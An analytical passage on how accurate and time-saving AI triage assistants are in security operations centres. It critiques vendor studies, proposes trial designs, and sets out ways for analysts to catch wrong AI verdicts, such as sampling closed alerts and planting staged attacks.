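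In July and August 2025, CSA randomly assigned 148 people with varying levels of SOC experience to work with or without Dropzone's tool. The unaided group used Amazon's and Microsoft's standard security products. Everyone investigated two alerts, one about access to files in Amazon's cloud and one about failed log-ins to Microsoft accounts. The aided group was 45% faster on the first and 61% faster on the second. Random assignment makes this better evidence on speed than a comparison between customers and non-customers.

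The published accuracy figures conflict. CSA says the aided group was 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives accuracy of 97% for the aided group against 86% for the unaided group on the first alert, and 85% against 81% on the second. Those are differences of 11 and 4 percentage points, or relative gains of 13% and 5%. Comparing error rates doesn't produce CSA's figures either, because the aided group made 79% fewer errors on the first alert and 21% fewer on the second.

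The most likely explanation is that the two sets of figures measure different things. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, the download page for the study, describes the 22–29% as accuracy in identifying the actions an investigation required, so the other figures may be the share of people who reached the right conclusion. However, Dropzone AI says in a blog post that aided analysts were 22–29% more likely to reach the right conclusion. If the figures do measure these different things, the blog post is wrong, and aided analysts were only 5–13% more likely to do so.

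If the percentages are shares of people and the groups were about equal in size, the 4-point difference on the second alert has a margin of error of around 12 points. The difference on the first alert is probably real.

None of these accounts mentions a wrong answer from the assistant. It was presumably right on the first alert, since 97% of the people who used it were. On the second, 15% of the people who used it made a mistake. The assistant may have misled them, or they may have overruled it or misunderstood correct information. CSA would have to publish the assistant's answers alongside the participants' to show which of these happened.

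The choice of alerts also limited which errors could appear. According to Virtualization Review, the study covered escalated alerts that needed a person to validate a malicious finding, so somebody had already decided not to close them. If both alerts were real attacks, as the descriptions suggest, someone who called every alert malicious would have been right both times. The study could therefore have recorded high accuracy even if the aided participants accepted everything the tool told them.

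Virtualization Review says the two groups' equal confidence shows that overreliance did not cause the better results. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. But someone who accepts the tool's mistakes may feel no more or less confident than anyone else. Confidence also seems to have been a poor guide to accuracy in this study, since the groups' accuracy on the first alert differed by 11 points while their confidence was almost the same.

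The results also don't establish that the tool protects analysts from fatigue. Completeness scores fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without the tool and by 16% with it, and the unaided group's reports became shorter. A comparison of only two alerts can't show whether these changes came from tiredness or from differences between the alerts. The aided group's reports may have stayed long because the software wrote much of the text, and its output doesn't get shorter when the user is tired.

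After the study, 94% of participants viewed AI more positively. Dropzone calls them "skeptical SOC analysts" on its download page, but says in its blog post that their average attitude beforehand was 8.6 out of 10.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how University of South Florida researchers timed an assistant on real alerts without a vendor's involvement. Two researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built the assistant, which collected evidence and drafted reports. They processed each of eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and alternated which came first.

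| | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First time working on the ticket | 15.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Second time working on the ticket | 10.4 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The order of the attempts mattered a great deal, because on the second attempt the researcher already knew much of the answer. First attempts took 37% less time with the tool than without it, and second attempts took 33% less. The paper's figure of about 40% matches the average saving per ticket only if the average excludes the ticket that took longer with the tool. Including that ticket lowers the average to 30%.

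A saving of about a third is close to Microsoft's figure from live operations, but eight tickets are too few to conclude much from the agreement. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that they were testing their own tool.

The paper also describes a wrong verdict by the assistant. An alert flagged a web request as a possible attempt to inject database commands, and the assistant agreed and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to examine the traffic, it found a request for an ordinary image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)" and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The analyst caught this mistake, but the paper doesn't report how many of the assistant's verdicts were right or wrong, or how often the researchers missed a wrong one. Its reported time savings therefore have the same gap as the vendors' figures.

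*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether savings like these would pay for an assistant. It points out that most industry figures measure elapsed time rather than labour. An analyst may open an incident, then handle two others while waiting for a colleague's reply. A shorter wait reduces resolution time but may not save the team any labour.

Their model does include some of the cost of errors. With E for the assistant's accuracy, η for the share of the usual time a task takes when the assistant is right, and β for the extra work its mistakes cause, the relative time per task is:

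time with assistant ÷ time without = E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

An assistant that is right 90% of the time, cuts task time by 30% when it is right, and adds 30% when it is wrong would save 24% overall. This assumes that analysts catch every mistake and redo the task. Casoria and colleagues also set undetected mistakes to zero in their simulations, yet most of the configurations they tested lost money, and only very accurate assistants with low set-up costs were reliably profitable.

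They also give a formula for how many undetected mistakes a day would cancel the savings, dividing the daily saving by the average cost of a missed attack. Their figures for a large SOC imply that analysts' time costs about $4,800 a day. An assistant that cut this by a quarter would save about $1,200 a day before its own costs. One extra $100,000 missed attack every 12 weeks would cancel that saving. None of the time studies could show whether an assistant causes more or fewer misses than that.

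Publishing separate counts of missed attacks and false alarms is not hard. *SIR-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of an agent that investigates security incidents, reports that the agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). It compares these results with typical figures for analysts from "SOC operational data", including a detection rate of 85–90%. Analysts in working SOCs see different cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent would beat them on the same ones. As of early December, no vendor appears to have published a trial in 2026 that measured both analysts' time and their responses to wrong verdicts.

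### A trial of both speed and error

Bono and colleagues say that a randomised trial in live operations would give stronger evidence than their own study. Such a trial would need to change what counts as a resolved incident. Timing can stop when an analyst correctly closes a harmless alert, but for an attack it should stop only when somebody contains the attack. If an analyst closes the invoice email after three minutes and a colleague discovers the stolen password nine days later, the resolution time is at least nine days. If nobody discovers it, the attack remains unresolved when the trial ends. Survival analysis, a standard method for durations that may not have ended, can include such cases without inventing an end date, and can also keep investigations that last longer than 12 hours.

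Researchers would have to know which alerts were attacks, including the ones everybody missed. They could have a red team stage attacks during normal work, and have experts review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the assistant's verdict. These methods would find mistakes that reopening rates miss. Researchers could also plant a benign verdict on a staged attack, since the red team can stop before causing any harm. Doing this with a real attack in a working SOC would be unethical.

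A laboratory stage could come first, because attacks are too rare in live work for researchers to measure error rates precisely. Each analyst would judge some alerts unaided and different ones with the assistant, in random order. The alerts should include both attacks and harmless events, and the assistant's mistakes should include both real and planted ones. Researchers would record active working time, and report time and errors separately for the assistant's right and wrong verdicts on each kind of alert. Otherwise, the average time saved would count quick acceptance of wrong verdicts as a benefit.

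Suppose unaided analysts miss 18% of attacks, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that an equally good assisted team misses no more than 21%. They would need nearly 2,600 judgements of real attacks in each condition, and somewhat more because each analyst's mistakes tend to be similar. With 100 analysts, that means 26 attacks per person in each condition. If one alert in five were an attack and each alert took three minutes, each analyst would need about 13 hours to complete both conditions. At $60 an hour, the analysts' time would cost about $78,000.

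Attacks would be more common in this laboratory stage than in most SOCs, which could make analysts unusually suspicious of benign verdicts. The live stage would test whether the results hold when attacks are rare. Researchers could randomize the order in which teams receive the assistant. They should publish their rules for excluding data in advance, since reopened incidents fell by either 19% or 68% depending on whether one filter was applied. The live stage should also last well beyond three months, because Microsoft's time saving appeared only from the third month and analysts' trust in the assistant may take at least as long to settle.

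## Ways of working that catch wrong verdicts

A team that already uses an assistant has to deal with its mistakes before any such trial is done. It can change what analysts see before they decide, or change which alerts people review. Most of these measures use up some of the time the assistant saves. The comparisons below use the earlier batch of 1,000 reported emails, in which the agent calls 880 benign and 24 of those are phishing.

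### Deciding before the verdict appears

An analyst can read the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the model's verdict. This is meant to catch wrong verdicts that the analyst would have rejected unaided. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a planted benign verdict on phishing emails caught 54% of them, while unaided analysts caught 83% of the same emails. At those rates, analysts would catch about 20 of the 24 missed emails unaided and about 13 after seeing the verdict.

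At the trial's speeds, analysts would need about seven more hours per 1,000 emails to judge every email unaided before seeing the agent's verdict. Someone would also have to settle their disagreements with the agent. Unaided analysts called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, so they would disagree with the agent's benign verdict on about 320 emails, only 20 of them phishing. If analysts then switch to the agent's verdict, the extra work achieves little. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment always gave their own diagnosis first, yet still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high.

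The other evidence also comes from outside security and is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research in which committing to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 people on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures meant to force people to think failed to reduce the AI's influence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. However, people often found the most effective versions frustrating, and a SOC analyst would have to use them all day.

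A team could reserve this method for alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm. The team could also use the recorded first judgements to count how often analysts switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and so measure overreliance in handling those alerts without a separate group of unaided analysts.

### Evidence and arguments without a verdict

The assistant can also do the searching and leave the conclusion to the analyst. For the invoice email, it would show where the link leads, who else received the message and whether the sender has written before, but it would not give a verdict. This targets the same mistakes and still saves search time, but the analyst loses the help of correct verdicts.

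The most detailed evidence comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a judgement with a confidence score. Online workers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output and a tenth worked unaided, with about 72 people per group. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where it was about 60% accurate.

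Search results with quotations raised workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other display improved it significantly. On sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, workers who saw these results were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The unaided figures are slightly inconsistent, because 71.3% and 61.5% should average about 67%, not 69.3%. The gain where the fact-checker was right may therefore be closer to five percentage points than eight.

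Workers who also saw the reasoning and the judgement were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone.

Quotations stopped helping with the difficult sentences as the workers gained experience. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate than working alone. Experienced analysts might likewise gain little accuracy from seeing only the evidence, though it could still save them time.

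Hiding the verdict also does more harm when the assistant is usually right. About 97% of the benign verdicts in the email example are correct, and hiding them would bring back many of the false alarms they prevent. It makes more sense to hide verdicts on alerts where the assistant's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues got their best result similarly, by accepting the fact-checker's verdicts where its confidence was high and having workers judge the remaining sentences using quotations. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But it relied on a majority vote among several workers for each remaining sentence, and few SOCs could spare that many analysts.

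Evidence can also mislead if the assistant searched in the wrong place. AIDA, from Tsegai and colleagues, keeps a log that distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed to run. Analysts would need to see this distinction too, but the researchers haven't tested how analysts use the log.

Another option is to show reasons for and against each verdict. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw both, but the difference could be due to chance. When Jain and colleagues tried showing opposing arguments, people performed about as well as they did unaided, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

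In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right, but only 5.3 points, and not significant, where it was wrong. Showing two answers also narrowed the choice on the many questions that had more than two possible answers, but it can't do that for an alert, which is either malicious or benign.

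Two arguments take longer to read than one, and there is little evidence that they help people catch wrong verdicts. The assistant might help more by naming the one fact that would most quickly prove its verdict wrong, such as a mismatch between the sender's address and the supplier's record, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Confidence displays that reflect unequal costs

A verdict of "benign, 85% confident" means a 15% chance of an attack, though it sounds reassuring. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being an attack. A better display would show the 15% next to the 9% threshold and recommend escalation. This is meant to catch attacks that the assistant considers unlikely but possible. The display takes no longer to read, but analysts would need more time to investigate the extra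 escalations.

The simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir also compared three displays for each of its two classifiers, using fixed rules in place of analysts. For the label-only display, the rule escalated alerts with an attack probability above 50%. For the display of uncorrected confidence scores, the researchers assumed that analysts would require 70% before escalating. The cost-based display used corrected probabilities, and the researchers assumed that analysts always followed its recommendation.

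| Display and assumed threshold | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected confidence, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Cost-based, 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The paper concludes that badly designed confidence displays cause more missed attacks, but this follows from its assumption that analysts would wait for 70% confidence. Even then, the random forest missed hardly any more attacks than with the label alone, and its total cost was slightly lower. The simulation supports the lower threshold, but it can't show how people would respond to the display. The researchers plan to test that with 25 students and 15 practitioners.

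People may respond badly to confidence scores. In the fact-checking experiments, showing people an AI judgement with a confidence score significantly lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while the effect of showing the judgement alone was less clear. The scores also have to distinguish risky alerts from safe ones. If the agent gave all 880 emails it labelled benign the same 2.7% chance of being phishing, a rule that closed emails scoring below 9% would still close all 24 attacks among them.

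### A fixed structure for the investigation

A fixed structure sets out what analysts should check before they decide. It is meant to stop them from closing an alert on a single clue, such as the "404" responses that led junior analysts to dismiss alerts in the field study described earlier.

In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC to develop a 13-step process in four stages. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, looks for related alerts, examines the affected machine and its traffic, and then looks for evidence that an attack succeeded, but the process doesn't prescribe a conclusion.

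Researchers tested the structure with ten newly hired first-line analysts in a copy of the SOC's systems, without an AI assistant. Five used the structure and five worked as usual. Each judged 80 alerts, and the researchers measured accuracy on the alerts that a more experienced analyst had labelled.

| Correct decisions | With the structure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that needed escalation | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
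| Alerts that didn't | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All labelled alerts | 92% | 82% |

The share of correct decisions rose by ten percentage points when analysts had the structure. According to the abstract, these analysts were 2.5 times more likely to be right, but that figure compares the odds of a correct decision.

The analysts' comments suggest why the structure helped. One analyst working without it dismissed traffic from a botnet, a network of infected computers, because the connection had only ten packets, below a cut-off of 50 that the SOC associated with password-guessing attacks. An analyst using the structure correctly escalated an alert of a type that was "never interesting for us", apparently because the other steps had produced more evidence.

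The experiment was small, and the researchers gave the structure to the first five recruits rather than assigning it at random. Two of the analysts without it did about as well on attacks as those with it, while the other three caught between 38% and 63% of them. A few weaker recruits could therefore explain much of the difference.

Kersten and colleagues didn't measure how long the 13-step process took. Junior analysts in the later field study took a median of four actions per investigation, so using the process for every alert would probably be slow. A team could require it only before closing alerts about important systems.

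AIDA also requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate one, averaging 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation. A similar rule for analysts might have them name a harmless explanation before closing an alert, such as "authorised scan, confirmed with the network team", rather than write "nothing found".

### Closing only some types of alert automatically

A team can limit the damage from false negatives by auto-closing alerts only where a missed attack would do little harm. In the email example, auto-closing was cheaper than having analysts read every email with its verdict shown, as long as an extra missed attack cost less than about $400 on average. Suppose a missed phishing email costs $50 in a customer feedback mailbox and $5,000 in the finance department. The team should then auto-close feedback emails labelled benign and have analysts read the finance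 ones, even if the agent is equally accurate on both.

One company in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues had started with a narrow use, triaging alerts about impossible travel with a language model, according to its head of security. Starting with one alert type makes errors easier to study, but mistakes on this type aren't necessarily minor, because an intruder with a stolen account can do serious damage.

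The alert type alone is a poor guide to the consequences of a wrong verdict. A scan of a public website may be routine, while the same scan from inside the network may mean an intruder is already there. The team also has to consider whether another alert would reveal the attack later. If attackers learn which alerts nobody reads, they can try to make their activity look like the kind that triggers those alerts.

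### A second analyst or a second model

Some SOCs already require two people to approve important decisions. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that at least two people had to approve a playbook before the team released it. SOCs could apply the same rule to closed alerts, but it would be expensive.

At the trial's rates, analysts who see the verdicts would close about 750 of the 880 emails that the agent labels benign, including 11 phishing emails. A second analyst would need about 30 hours to recheck the closed emails without seeing the verdict or the first decision, and would catch about nine of the 11 attacks while raising about 260 more false alarms. The estimate of nine may be too high, because it assumes that the two analysts' mistakes are independent, and an email that fools one person is probably more likely to fool another.

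Rechecking alerts that the assistant called malicious but the analyst closed takes much less time. In the example, analysts would close about 23 of the 120 flagged emails, and about half of those would be phishing. Rechecking them would take about an hour and could recover up to nine attacks. This catches correct warnings that analysts overruled, but not the assistant's false negatives.

A second model takes little analyst time if people review only the alerts on which the two models disagree. Its value depends on how often it repeats the first model's mistakes:

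share of attacks both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two models each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, 4% of attacks will get past both. If the second model repeats half of the first one's misses, 10% will.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In triage, they may also receive the same incomplete evidence. When AIDA missed an attack alert in its second test, all three reasoning agents had relied on the same incomplete search. In the main test, three of AIDA's seven missed attacks had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number, so another reader of the same line would have had little basis for telling them apart.

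AIDA's final reviewer was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed attacks. In the main test it overturned 31 of the first agent's decisions, all correctly, but all 31 were false alarms.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested a different model as the reviewer, though on code, tutorials and presentation scripts rather than alerts. The 30 items contained 150 planted errors, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had generated them all. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer scored no higher than Claude.

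Changing the search may help more than changing the model. The five original ALERT-BENCH designs all used the same model. Escalating every alert that at least one of them escalated would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, compared with 60% for the best design alone, but it would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts instead of one.

### Checking a sample of closed alerts

A team can estimate how many attacks it is missing by having someone re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. This can catch mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice, including alerts that were wrongly closed automatically. The reviewer shouldn't see the assistant's verdict, because a wrong one could mislead them too and make the assistant look much more accurate than it is. Mixing in some escalated alerts would stop the reviewer from assuming that everything in the sample is harmless.

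If a share q of closed alerts are attacks, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the email example with auto-closing, q is 24 ÷ 880, or 2.7%. A sample of 100 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one phishing email, and contains 2.7 on average. Reading the sample takes about four hours at the trial's unaided speed. If the reviewer catches 83% of phishing emails, as unaided analysts did in the trial, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 90%.

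A team needs a far larger sample of closed alerts when attacks are rare. If one closed alert in 1,000 is an attack, the team needs to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including an attack. At ten minutes per alert, that would take 500 hours.

The same formula shows what a team can conclude from a sample with no attacks in it. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n. If a reviewer finds no attacks in n alerts, and would have recognised any that were there, the team can be 95% confident that the true share of attacks is below about 3/n. For a sample of 100, that limit is 3%, or about 26 of the 880 emails, so the sample couldn't rule out the 24 attacks in this example. With 300 clean checks, the limit would be about 1%, or nine emails.

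A team can find more attacks with the same effort by checking more of the risky alerts. Suppose 180 of the 880 emails look riskier, perhaps because they came from new senders and went to the finance department. Suppose also that this group includes 18 of the 24 phishing emails. A random sample of 100 emails would contain fewer than three phishing emails on average, while a sample of 80 from the riskier group and 20 from the rest would contain about eight.

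The team then has to weight the results. Each attack in the riskier sample stands for 180 ÷ 80 = 2.25 emails, and each attack in the other sample stands for 700 ÷ 20 = 35. Without the weights, the team would find eight attacks in 100 emails and estimate about 70 missed attacks instead of 24. A single attack found in the other sample adds 35 to the estimate, so the team should combine the results of several batches.

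The assistant's search record can help identify risky closures. In the main comparison by Tsegai and colleagues, the published counts imply that about 18% of dismissals after searches that returned no records were missed attacks, compared with about 9% of other dismissals. The assistant's confidence is a less reliable guide, because a team that used it to choose which closures to check would be least likely to check the most confident mistakes. The sample should therefore always include some ordinary closures.

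### Planting known attacks in the queue

Sampling shows which mistakes got through, but not whether the analyst would have made them without the assistant. To test this, the team can stage an attack that raises an alert, change the assistant's verdict to benign, and give the alert to some analysts with that verdict and to others with no verdict. The difference between the two groups' closure rates measures overreliance.

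Detecting an effect as large as the one in Bono's trial would take about 40 planted alerts with a wrong verdict and 40 without one. Ten analysts who each received one alert a week could finish in about eight weeks. At ten minutes per alert, the analysts would spend about 13 hours in total, and staging the attacks would take more work.

To create such alerts, Kersten and colleagues changed the internal addresses in recorded malware traffic to unused ones in the customer's network, then replayed the traffic through the SOC's detection tools. They did this in a copy of the SOC's systems, where a mistake couldn't interrupt anyone's work.

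In a live queue, a planted alert could lead an analyst to block a real address or wake a colleague at night, so someone who knows about the test must be ready to stop the response. The team must also remove planted alerts from its statistics and from any data the assistant learns from. A more serious danger is that analysts will mistake a real attack for a test. They may also resent tests that managers use to judge them individually, so it is better to report results only for the whole team.

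Frequent planted errors would also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Analysts who saw that many wrong verdicts at work would probably stop trusting the assistant. The results would also be misleading if the planted attacks were much easier or harder to spot than real ones.

The team can use the same staged attacks to test the assistant if it leaves the assistant's verdicts unchanged. This works even when the system closes alerts automatically, because the team knows which attacks should have appeared.

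### Figures to track

A team needs only a few figures to follow these mistakes. The last column uses the email example and the trial's error rates.

| Figure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks among benign verdicts | Attacks found in a random sample of benign verdicts ÷ number sampled | 2.7% |
| Assistant's recall | Attacks flagged ÷ (attacks flagged + estimated attacks among benign verdicts) | 80% |
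| Overreliance on benign verdicts | Share of planted attacks closed with a benign verdict − share closed with no verdict | 29 points |
| Correct warnings overruled | Flagged attacks that analysts closed ÷ all flagged attacks | 12% |
| Investigation load | Malicious verdicts ÷ all alerts | 12% |

If the team samples by risk, the first figure needs the weights described above. The fourth figure depends on rechecking flagged alerts that analysts closed, because otherwise correct warnings that analysts overruled look like false positives.

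Tsegai and colleagues use investigation load to measure how much work reaches analysts. It is the easiest measure to calculate but also the easiest to misread, because an assistant that closes every alert has a load of zero. Of the original ALERT-BENCH designs, the one with the lowest load sent analysts only 8.5% of alerts but missed 54% of the attacks.

A high average recall can also hide low recall on an important alert type, so the team should calculate recall separately for such types when it has enough attacks to do so. It should repeat the checks whenever the vendor changes the model, and regularly in between, because benign verdicts can become less reliable within a week even when the model stays the same, as they did at CrowdStrike.
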